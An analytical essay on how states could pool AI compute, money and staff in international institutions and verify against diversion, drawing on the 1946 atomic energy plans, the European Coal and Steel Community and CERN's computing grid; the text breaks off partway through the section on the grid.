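# Pooling AI resources in international institutions, and how members can check that they are not diverted

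## What pooling AI resources means and what members need to check

States pool resources when they put money, equipment or people into one project that they govern together. In AI, the resources most worth pooling are data, money, skilled staff and above all compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the computing time those chips supply. States pool partly to share costs, because the largest AI projects cost more than most governments will spend alone. They also do it for reassurance, since two states that build something together have less reason to fear what the other is building.

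A joint project carries the risk that a member, the institution's staff or managers, or the state hosting the machines may use the pooled resources for a purpose the members never agreed to. Nuclear inspectors call this diversion, and the term also fits AI. Verification is any process by which members judge whether the others are keeping the agreement.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue briefly that agreements to pool AI resources are already "highly verifiable" without any new technology. They reason that states regularly create institutions to deal with shared problems, and that these institutions, by design, tend to give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing what they contribute. They concede that most past examples concerned low-stakes matters, but they cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which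 directly affected security and prosperity by putting the coal and steel industries of six states under a common authority in the 1950s. If they are right, states that distrust one another could start a joint AI project now, and the only remaining obstacles would be political and financial.

### Pooling among the other AI agreements

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families by what it takes to verify them. They rate one or two examples from each family twice, once as if states put the agreement into effect today and once assuming five years of serious work on verification.

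| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond | No | Maybe |
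| Regulate | Rules on data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling rates well mostly because of how it compares with transfers. A state that ships chips abroad can no longer see how they are used, so it depends on the receiver to show that it has not resold them or given them to its army. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose team led the work, writes in its summary that the sender has to believe the risk of misuse is tolerable relative to the benefits. In a pooling agreement, the chips go to an institution that the contributor helps to govern, so the contributor keeps a say in how they are used and can presumably see what they are used for.

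*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) divides the field differently, grouping 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Joint research and the distribution of benefits are the models closest to pooling. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) instead uses "pooling" to mean making decisions in common bodies where a state may have to give up its veto. It helps to distinguish the two senses, because a state can pool its chips and still keep its veto.

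Harack and colleagues give four examples of pooling, which differ widely in their stakes. In the mildest, states combine some AI resources for a shared aim such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on poverty, health and other issues. In the second, they build "defensive" AI to protect people from rogue or uncontrolled AI, an idea from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the third, they jointly try to build transformative AI, which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the fourth and most demanding, members pursue the most dangerous class of AI in one common project and ban it everywhere else, so they must check the data centres outside the project as well as the one inside it.

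The "yes" in the ratings applies to the mildest of these examples. The verdict on pooling AI resources for political purposes in general is in the accompanying text, and the harder cases have no separate ratings.

Members of any of these projects would want to verify three components: the rules on how the project creates and uses AI, the delivery of what each member promised, and the guards that keep resources on their agreed purpose. Delivery is easy to verify because the institution can see whether the chips have arrived, although it may also want to check that nobody has tampered with them. For the rules, Harack and colleagues refer to their chapter on regulation, but they rate regulation of data-centre computations as unverifiable today. For the guards, they refer to the controls on transfers, which they rate as verifiable subject to the proviso about tolerable risk. They rate pooling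 itself as verifiable without conditions, even though two of its components rely on these methods.

One can partly reconcile these ratings. The chapter on regulation concentrates on the hardest case, in which a state wants to keep military or intelligence work secret from the people checking it. A joint project with no secrets from its owners could open its logs to all of them, and ordinary methods may then be enough. That seems right for a project on crop yields, but much less convincing for defensive AI, where members would want to keep the code from many people, possibly including one another's staff. For defensive AI, Harack and colleagues themselves call for verifiable control over the institution's personnel, data centres, training and fine-tuning (the later adjustment of a trained model's behaviour).

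The report's argument for pooling is also very brief, taking up about two of its 130-odd pages, with one paragraph on the design of the institution. That paragraph identifies the central difficulty, which is to make an institution open enough for its members to trust but secure enough for sensitive work. It goes no further, on the grounds that institutional design is a well-established field. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that the evidence for the claim has to come from the record of actual institutions.

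### What members could lose

Five kinds of resource can be secretly diverted from a joint AI project, and some are much easier to detect than others.

Money is the most familiar pooled resource. A manager can divert it by overpaying a friendly supplier, or a member can steer contracts to companies in its own country. Both leave a trail in financial records, which governments have long experience examining. Harack and colleagues do not cover the verification of financial data in their study.

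Equipment is nearly as easy to check, because chips are physical objects. If someone resells a chip or swaps it for an inferior one, an inspection can find the empty slot or the wrong part in the rack.

Somebody can divert computing time by running the wrong job while the chips stay where they are and the electricity bill looks normal. The same hardware can serve many purposes, and its owner cannot tell them apart by looking. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

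Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so members can't detect it by taking inventory. Harack and colleagues write that controlling data is possible in theory, but that it is extremely difficult to prove credibly that nobody has copied it.

Staff take know-how with them when they return home. An engineer on a three-year secondment learns which training methods work and, just as valuable, which ones waste time. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. It is also unclear what would count as diversion, since a government may join a project largely to train its own people. Forbidding them to use what they learned would defeat that purpose, but without any restrictions the project's most portable asset would be unprotected.

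Seizure by the host state is a separate risk. Members can post their own guards at a site, as states do at their embassies, but the host can still take it by force. Even without force, the host controls which people and equipment reach the building and can monitor the signals that come out. Harack and colleagues say that every verification scheme must assume seizure is possible, however unlikely. A seizure would be obvious without an audit, so the members' task is to make it unrewarding, for instance by reserving the right to wipe the machines. Harack and colleagues consider this option for a neutral data centre, which is under neutral institutional control and checked by all parties.

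### How members find out

Members of a joint institution have five ordinary sources of information about these risks. Accounts and audits are the obvious source for money and anything the institution has to buy. Auditors work largely from the institution's own records, which is a weakness if the managers are cheating, so members tend to want an auditor from outside.

Members can also measure stocks and flows by comparing what a facility should hold, according to its records, with what they find there. Nuclear inspectors call this a material balance. Chips can simply be counted. Computing time takes a little more work, but Harack and colleagues note that the total available is known and finite, so the more of it the declared uses account for, the less remains for undeclared ones. Suppose a joint centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the members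 can trace 7 million of these to approved jobs, 200,000 hours remain unexplained, the equivalent of about 280 chips running all month. Whether that is reassuring depends on what 280 chips can do, and on whether the approved jobs were labelled accurately, which members cannot tell by counting hours.

Members can also check on each other informally when their staff work together. People who share an office notice which team has gone quiet and which machines are always busy, without a formal inspection. Harack and colleagues are wary of relying on people where stakes are high. They argue that interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers can help in low-stakes settings, but that a state with something to hide can keep witnesses out of reach or employ only loyal people. A mixed staff should make that harder, because no single government picks the whole team. However, it also means that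 more people could take know-how out of the institution.

A member's delegates on the governing body can see budgets and plans, ask for documents, and threaten to withhold next year's contribution if they don't get them. But they mostly see what the managers choose to show them. Publication is the remaining source of information, and perhaps the best one for open science, because a research centre that spends heavily and publishes little invites questions from everyone. It doesn't help with results that members have agreed to keep secret.

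These sources work well for checking money and equipment but unevenly for computing time. They help very little once a file of weights has been copied, so members would have to rely on preventing the copying. How much members can check also depends on the type of institution. Maas and Villalobos count loose groupings such as the G7 as international institutions, alongside formal organisations founded by treaty. A pool that states ran as a club, with no staff or accounts of its own, would have few of the five sources, and the "by design" part of the Oxford argument would hardly apply to it.

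### Why institutions inform their members

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions help governments cooperate by supplying information. He thought governments often fail to cooperate even when they share an interest, because each is unsure what the others will do and whether it would find out in time. He drew on the economics of the used-car market, where sellers know more about their cars than buyers do, so wary buyers turn down good cars along with bad ones. In his view, institutions ease this problem by setting standards by which governments can judge one another, making monitoring easier, and bringing the same governments together so often that a reputation for cheating becomes damaging.

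Keohane's argument covers rules and understandings of all kinds. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, asked what a formal organisation adds, and identified centralization and independence. Centralization gives a pool one standing body where records collect. A joint project needs such a body anyway to pay its bills and allocate its machines, so running it produces much of the information that members want. Independence gives the staff some autonomy from any single government, so a suspicious member can give their report more weight than a rival's assurances. Hooghe and Marks add that states delegate to international agents to reduce the difficulty of cooperating, which is greater in larger organisations and those with broader remits.

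This is the best theoretical support for the Oxford claim, but it does not account for the risk that independent managers can misuse the pool themselves. They also control much of the information members would use to judge them.

### Why states may refuse to be open

States agree to less openness than its usefulness would suggest. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a transparency-security tradeoff in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), now a standard reference in the debate on AI verification. For an arms control deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to reveal cheating without giving the monitoring side too large a military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Where the tradeoff is severe, no deal can meet both requirements.

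They set this out in a formal model with two states, one that may arm in secret and one that watches. Take first a deal without inspections, where the watcher has only its own spies and satellites. In each period the first state can spend k on a covert programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Keeping the deal is worth a surplus S to the two sides together, which is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Call G what the first state gains from being newly armed, compared with what it would get once the deal had collapsed, and let δ be the weight it puts on the next period. The deal can hold only if

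δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it by cheating. A cheater can lose the reward in two ways: the programme succeeds and everyone sees the result, or it fails and the watcher catches it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 5, the right side is 0.35. If the watcher catches one failed attempt in ten, the left side is only 0.17, so cheating is worthwhile. The deal becomes possible once the chance of catching a failed attempt reaches roughly one in three.

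Inspections increase openness (τ), which helps sustain a deal. But in the model they can also shift the expected outcome of a war in the inspecting side's favor. If that shift is large enough, the inspecting side may do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman find that under some conditions no degree of openness can sustain a deal.

Their historical cases all come from military rivalry. In their reading, Iraq had no forbidden weapons to protect after the Gulf War but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower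 could monitor by itself. Tolerance for inspection can change, however. In a 2026 book, Vaynman traces some agreements with intensive verification to periods of domestic political uncertainty, when states that had expected a rival to deceive them took a calculated risk.

The tradeoff should be milder for pooling than for arms control, because members open a shared site rather than their own bases and can keep whatever they want to hide at home. This is probably the strongest reason to take the Oxford claim seriously. It helps the host state less, because outsiders work on its territory. It also fails for an exclusive project, whose members would have to let others check their own data centres too.

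Harack and colleagues say the severity of the tradeoff depends heavily on how much a check reveals beyond compliance. A check that revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are more pessimistic in *Dual Use Deception*. They start from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that try to restrain the military uses risk limiting the civilian ones. Harack and colleagues reply that such work did not consider computing methods that let one party test another's data without seeing it. One such method, confidential computing, is sold commercially and built into recent chips. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that it is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

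Until stronger verification methods are available, a pool that holds a valuable model faces a tradeoff between letting members check how it is used and keeping it from being copied. To check how the others are using the model, a member's staff would want to read the code, run tests and talk to the engineers. The same access would help them copy the weights or learn enough to build another model at home. Coal is easier to inspect in this respect, because counting wagons doesn't help an inspector take the coal.

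## The 1946 atomic energy plan and the European Coal and Steel Community

In the five years after the Second World War, Western governments twice proposed putting materials needed for war under a common authority. The first proposal, for atomic energy, failed at the United Nations. The second, for coal and steel, became a treaty, which Harack and colleagues cite as a case of pooling that affected core state interests. The atomic energy plan contains a much fuller argument about how pooling would expose cheats, but only the coal and steel treaty was put into practice.

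### Why inspecting national plants would not be enough

In January 1946 the United States needed a position for the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for advice. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that developed the atomic bomb. The consultants published their findings that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

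The consultants started from the proposal most people had in mind, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. But most of the steps from uranium to a power station are also steps towards a bomb. A state could lawfully dig mines and build reactors, and break its promise only at the very end. Inspectors would find the same plants in an honest country as in a dishonest one, so they would have to judge what the owners intended.

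Barnard and colleagues doubted that any inspectorate could detect diversion to weapons. It would have to cover every stage from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. It would also have to know as much as the people it was inspecting, in a fast-changing field. Inspectors can't look for a factory that works on a principle they don't know, and an agency that only inspected would do no research through which they could learn it.

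The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse. By one estimate they cited, guarding against diversion at a single nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Companies would fear for their industrial secrets. Some governments would bribe or threaten inspectors, others would be falsely accused of it, and every visit would be a public challenge to a country's good faith. The consultants also expected that few able scientists would want a job policing other people's work.

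Rivalry between states lay behind all this. A state that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme, so a system that leaves this suspicion in place also gives states a reason to cheat. The consultants concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection and similar police methods. But they still regarded inspection as vital, and spent the rest of the report on how to make it easier.

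### Joint ownership and the "red light"

The 1946 plan proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run all the plants that made bomb material, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. It would hire staff from many countries. States and companies could do less dangerous atomic work under licence.

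Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. By this test, mining uranium was dangerous because it supplied the raw material. Medical radioactive tracers and small research reactors were safe. Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants thought states could run them if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with another form of the same element that made it unsuitable for weapons and was hard to remove. The Authority's own plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from these safer reactors, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. So about half of all atomic power would have remained an international monopoly.

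Once the Authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, any mine opened by a state would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". They observed that it is much easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to show that a lawful one is being run for an unlawful purpose.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one state in ten is secretly working on a bomb. If every state may mine uranium, and all of them do, finding a mine in a state leaves the probability that it is cheating at 10%. Now suppose that mining is banned outside the Authority, and that inspectors would find an unlicensed mine in 60% of the cheating states and in 1% of the honest ones, where a rogue company had opened it. Finding such a mine then raises the probability that its host is cheating from 10% to about 87%.

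The consultants relied on geology and scale to make hidden mines easier to find, since the ban alone would not. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and experts believed that rich deposits occurred only under special conditions, so the Authority could concentrate its surveys on a limited area. A secret programme large enough to matter would also need many big and unusual installations to turn ore into a bomb, and the consultants thought it should be impossible to hide them all. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

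The Authority's ordinary work would produce much of the remaining information. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice and would notice if something was wrong. It could also choose methods that made checking easier, for example by leaving alone a deposit that was difficult to audit or using the enrichment process that was easiest to control. This is a more specific version of the Oxford claim that institutions inform their members "by design", since the people who plan the plant also plan how to detect theft from it.

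The plan gives much less detail about how states would monitor the Authority itself. The Authority would have been the only lawful owner of bomb material and, because the consultants wanted it to study explosives, the world's leading centre of expertise on atomic weapons. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. States would also learn about its work from their own nationals on the staff and through the licensing of reactors. They left the details to whoever wrote the charter. The plan therefore does least to address the risk of diversion by the institution's own managers, which should worry members more as the pool becomes more valuable.

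The plan also risked spreading know-how, because other governments could not judge it without learning some American secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise develop atomic weapons within five. The consultants thought any scheme of international control would carry this risk, and proposed to limit it by releasing information in stages, as the Authority needed it.

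Harack and colleagues make a milder version of this argument about AI when they write that pooling can make claims about a state's remaining resources easier to verify. The stronger version needs a ban on activity outside the pool, as in proposals to confine frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to one joint project. It also needs an essential input with few innocent uses. Uranium and thorium had little commercial importance in 1946, so a ban on private mining would have cost the world economy very little, but many ordinary businesses rely on AI chips. The existence of a data centre would be evidence of a violation only if states agreed to outlaw nearly all large ones. If they outlawed only some of the computing inside, inspectors would again have to judge what a lawful facility was being used for.

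### What a state would gain by seizing a plant

The Authority's plants would have to be on some state's territory, and Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend them against that state. They expected a UN guard to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a large advantage. If one state seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond.

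The remaining precautions were meant to give other states time to respond to a seizure. The Authority would keep stocks of bomb material as small as practical and denature them where it could. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. A seizure would therefore warn everyone at once and bring no immediate military gain.

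Two of the consultants, Oppenheimer and the chemical company executive Charles Thomas, soon helped to qualify this estimate. They were among twelve scientists connected with the wartime bomb project who wrote a statement on denaturing, which the government released in April as a supplement to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists thought that a country would need one to three years to build plants to purify denatured material and process enough for a significant number of bombs. If it had already built the plants in secret, it would need only some months. They warned against counting on a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. The protection against seizure thus depended in part on the Authority's ability to find secret plants.

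The arrangement would also have worked best among the large powers. A country with no plant on its territory would get the same warning as everyone else, but would have nothing to respond with and would need allies. The arrangement suits AI less well than uranium, because a state that seized a data centre holding a finished model might be able to use the model the same day. Putting a second data centre in a rival's country would preserve a balance, but it would not give anyone a year to react.

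### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American position. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman was unwilling to give up the bomb without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build one. Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the consultants' proposals to create the Authority and spread plants among countries, and their argument that any operation outside the Authority would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Baruch was vaguer about mines. He asked for "dominion" over uranium supplies, while the consultants had wanted the Authority to own or lease them.

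Baruch's main addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work, whereas the consultants had aimed only to give states a clear warning and time to act on it. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so he demanded that no veto should protect a violator. He argued that punishment had to be quick because, by his estimate, a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much faster if it had prepared in secret.

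He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The consultants had left the date open, but their schedule also delayed American concessions. Control of raw materials came first, so foreign geologists would survey Soviet territory early, while American plants and bombs stayed where they were. The consultants assured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

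Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite order, in which disarmament came before controls. He proposed a treaty to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American order would have exposed Soviet territory and industry while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet order would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

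The commission voted on 31 December 1946. The Soviet Union, which would not give up its veto, abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though diplomats debated it into 1948. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union kept developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

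The plan did not fail because of verification alone. The Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable. Perhaps no design would have satisfied them. Still, the episode casts some doubt on the idea that only politics and money stand in the way once a pool is verifiable. The consultants explained plausibly how the finished system would reveal cheating, but they had no plan for the transition to it that both sides considered safe.

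### From the Schuman Declaration to the Treaty of Paris

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. He said this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Jean Monnet, the head of France's economic planning office, had drafted the proposal with a few colleagues.

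Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, recalled in his memoirs that Schuman had written to him about French fears of a revived Germany. Schuman argued that rearmament always showed first in rising output of coal, iron and steel, and that the new organisation would let each country notice these early signs in the other. The public declaration also provided for a UN representative who would report twice a year on whether the organisation was keeping to its peaceful aims.

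France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and it came into force in July 1952. By then the negotiators had dropped the UN representative and left only a general duty to keep the United Nations informed. They had also added a council of ministers, whose consent the High Authority needed for some of its strongest measures, including production quotas in a crisis. No article restricted the manufacture of arms.

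The six states pooled a market and the power to regulate it. They abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves and gave the High Authority powers over prices, cartels and mergers. They did not pool the mines and mills, because under Article 83 the treaty did not affect the ownership of the companies. Private firms remained in private hands, and France kept its nationalised coal mines. The High Authority never held a stockpile of steel that someone could divert. Its main common asset was money, which it raised through a levy and borrowing.

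This makes the Community an unusual example of pooling. An AI version of it would leave every data centre with its present owner and give international officials the right to inspect the owners' books. In Harack and colleagues' classification, that is closer to regulation than to a joint project, and they rate regulation as much harder to verify.

### What the High Authority could find out

As a regulator, though, it had unusually good access to information. The treaty gave its officials direct powers over companies, so they did not have to ask governments for the figures.

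| Article | What the High Authority could do | Penalty for firms that did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Demand the information it needed for its work, and check it | Up to 1% of annual turnover; for delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover per day |
| 49 and 50 | Collect a levy on coal and steel production, normally of no more than 1% of average value | A surcharge of up to 5% for each quarter's delay |
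| 54 | Require firms to submit investment plans in advance, and give an opinion on them | For defying a ban on outside finance, a fine of up to the sum improperly spent |
| 60 and 64 | Require firms to publish their prices and conditions of sale | Up to twice the value of the improper sales |
| 86 | Send inspectors with the same powers as national tax officials | |

These powers supported one another. A firm had to declare its output to pay the levy, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the firm's books. Investment plans showed in advance where new furnaces would go. The High Authority could not veto a plan merely because it disliked the plan, but it could restrict a firm to its own funds for any project that depended on subsidies or discrimination prohibited by the treaty. Published prices let customers and competitors do some of the checking, since a buyer who was charged more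 than the list price had good reason to complain.

The treaty also dealt with commercial secrets, where transparency and security conflict less sharply. Article 47 obliged the High Authority to publish data that might be useful to governments and others, but forbade it to disclose a firm's costs or business relations. A company harmed by a leak could sue for damages in the Community's court. Firms therefore opened their books to international officials without revealing them to competitors. An AI institution could adopt similar rules for business information, but they would be less useful for protecting model weights, because damages do not recover a stolen copy.

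### Whether firms and governments complied

The High Authority collected its levy from 1953 and used its credit to borrow for investment in the industry. It had less success with its price rules. When demand for steel weakened in 1953, many producers quietly sold below their published price lists. The High Authority responded by allowing firms to depart from their lists by an average of 2.5% without publishing new ones. France and Italy challenged this, and in December 1954 the court struck it down because the treaty required firms to publish the prices they actually charged.

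A clearer case of diversion involved a fund that steelmakers paid into to subsidise imported scrap metal. In the late 1950s, officials discovered that dealers had passed off scrap from inside the Community as imported and claimed the subsidy. The fraud was similar to mislabelling a job on a shared computer, in that no scrap was missing but the paperwork described it falsely.

John Gillingham, among the historians most sceptical of the High Authority's power, argues in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991) that it failed to break the hold of the Ruhr coal producers, who continued to sell jointly despite the treaty's ban on cartels. He thinks the Community mattered mainly as a diplomatic settlement between France and Germany. Karen Alter and David Steinberg reach a similar verdict in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007), contrasting the wide powers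 granted by the treaty with the ways governments and firms worked around them.

The coal crisis that began in 1958 supports them. Unsold coal piled up at the pits, and in 1959 the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to set production quotas. The ministers refused, and governments protected their own mines with national measures. The Community declared its first manifest crisis only in 1980, for steel. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's functions, and it set quotas and fined firms that exceeded them.

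Most of these were failures of enforcement. The High Authority knew about the secret discounts, which is why it relaxed the rule, and the Ruhr's sales cartel could be detected without inspections. The High Authority often had enough information to show that firms were breaking the rules, but it lacked the will or the political backing to stop them. This gives some support to the Oxford report, which claims only that members can verify pooling agreements, not that they will enforce them. The scrap fraud is a reason for caution about verification, because the institution relied on documents that the cheats had supplied.

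### Could the Community have revealed rearmament?

Schuman's theory of warning has much less support. The Community's statistics covered coal, iron and steel up to rolled products such as plates and beams, but left out most of what factories made from them, so a tonne of plate for a tank looked much the same in the figures as a tonne for a merchant ship.

West German steel production more than doubled during the 1950s. On Schuman's reasoning, that should have alarmed France, but the obvious explanation was an economic boom that needed steel for cars, machines and buildings. The American consultants had identified this problem in 1946. The treaty allowed national steel industries and encouraged them to grow, so growth could not serve as a warning sign. Investment plans would have shown a new rolling mill, but not who would be buying its steel five years later.

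France also did not have to rely on the Community, because Allied troops occupied West Germany until 1955 and the Western powers had a security board there to enforce limits on its military industry. West Germany later rearmed openly, under agreements its neighbours had negotiated and signed in 1954. The Community therefore never faced a member trying to build an army in secret, and we can't tell from its record whether it would have caught one.

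The Community is better evidence that states will accept intrusive inspection soon after a war. France and Germany let foreign officials examine the accounts of industries that had armed them against each other, and the arrangement lasted for half a century. But when it began, Germany was defeated and occupied, and both countries were under American protection. The United States and China are not in a similar position today. To verify limits on weapons, the members joined Britain in the 1954 agreements to create a separate body with its own inspectors, the Western European Union's Agency for the Control of Armaments, rather than use the coal and steel figures.

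## CERN and its shared computing grid

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, around the same time as the Coal and Steel Community. Whereas the Community pooled a market, CERN's members pay into one budget, which buys particle accelerators, machines that drive subatomic particles into one another at close to the speed of light. The accelerators belong to the organisation, whichever state paid most towards them. Over the past two decades, physicists have also linked computing centres around the world to process the results. CERN therefore offers two precedents for AI, a jointly owned laboratory and a pool of compute that its contributors still control.

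### What members can see, and by what right

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Two-thirds of all the members must approve any new programme, such as a new accelerator, and define what it covers. Changing that definition takes another two-thirds vote. Members can therefore compare what they find with a written description of what their money is for.

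Members learn what goes on at CERN mainly by governing it, since the Convention provides for no inspectors. Each state may send two delegates to the Council, which adopts the budget, appoints the director-general and publishes the audited accounts. The law professor Kevin Frazier writes in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that one delegate is normally a leading scientist and the other a science administrator. This helps with verification because an official can read the accounts and a physicist can tell whether the science in them makes sense.

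Every member also has a seat on the Finance Committee, which examines the draft budget before the Council votes. Managers need the committee's permission to move money from one budget heading to another. Anyone who wanted to fund an undeclared project would have to take the money from a declared one, either by getting the members' permission or by falsifying the books.

External auditors look for the second possibility. The Council appoints them for three years at a time, and they certify that spending has followed the budget. The director-general must give them whatever information and help they need. The Council by custom chooses the national audit office of a member state, so the auditors don't depend on CERN's managers for their jobs.

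Members can also work out what the others owe. Every three years, the Council sets each state's share of the costs based on its average national income over the latest three years for which figures are available. The Council may cap the largest shares and make allowances for poorer members. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, like every other member. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Council accepts that it could not help falling behind.

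The people at CERN are probably a better source of information than any of these bodies. The staff may not take instructions from governments, but visitors greatly outnumber them. Frazier puts the research community at around 12,000 people from more than 70 countries. Most of them work for universities in their home countries and are free to talk about what they have seen. A manager who wanted to run an accelerator for a secret purpose would have to hide it from physicists who had waited months to use the machine.

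Members accept this openness partly because it covers only CERN itself. The Convention asks them to help with exchanges of people and information, but no state has to share anything it thinks would harm its security. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when CERN opened, and France tested one in 1960, but neither had to show its weapons laboratories to the other members. This fits the argument that pooling eases Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security tradeoff.

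### Why publication removes most of the motive

A member gains from secretly diverting shared resources only if this produces something the other members lack. CERN mainly produces knowledge about particles, which everyone can read once it appears in a journal. A government that secretly steered an experiment towards its own questions would gain a head start of a year or two. Its physicists would gain even less, because their careers depend on published work and they would have to keep these results secret.

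Physicists would also notice if a detector ran for a year and no papers followed. CERN does allow some temporary secrecy. Its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, keep unpublished results from each other so that each can check the other's discoveries independently, but everyone expects both to publish their results eventually.

The rule does little to protect money. A delegate can still try to win contracts for companies at home. Frazier notes that CERN does not guarantee that a country's contribution will return to its economy, which may increase the temptation. The rule also does not cover know-how, such as the skill of building superconducting magnets, though CERN's members generally want their engineers to bring that home.

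It is also hard to say how much the publication rule contributed to CERN's good record, because CERN's research is so harmless. Nobody has found a military use for the Higgs boson, for example, which CERN discovered in 2012. If CERN's results did help armies, publishing them would not prevent that, but would give every army access to them at the same time.

A publication rule would be enough for some AI projects. An institution that built models of crop disease could publish the weights, and then nobody would have a reason to steal them. But publishing the weights of a defensive AI system that can find weaknesses in computer networks would give them to the attackers it was meant to stop. The institution could publish papers and withhold the weights, but then the rule would no longer cover its most valuable product, and people would again have a reason to steal it.

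### How the computing grid pools capacity

CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), runs through a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. Four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, record its collisions. Each is an international collaboration of scientists with its own detector. CERN collected more than 250 petabytes of data in 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), as Brouwer reported in *Annual Progress Report status for 2025* (2026). That is far more than its own computers can process.

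The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, or WLCG, divides the work among about 170 data centres in 36 countries, by Frazier's count. CERN is Tier-0, which records the data and does the first processing. Large national or regional centres form Tier-1, and smaller ones, often at universities, form Tier-2. The centres' owners keep their machines and pay for the electricity, so their states contribute equipment and services to the grid instead of money.

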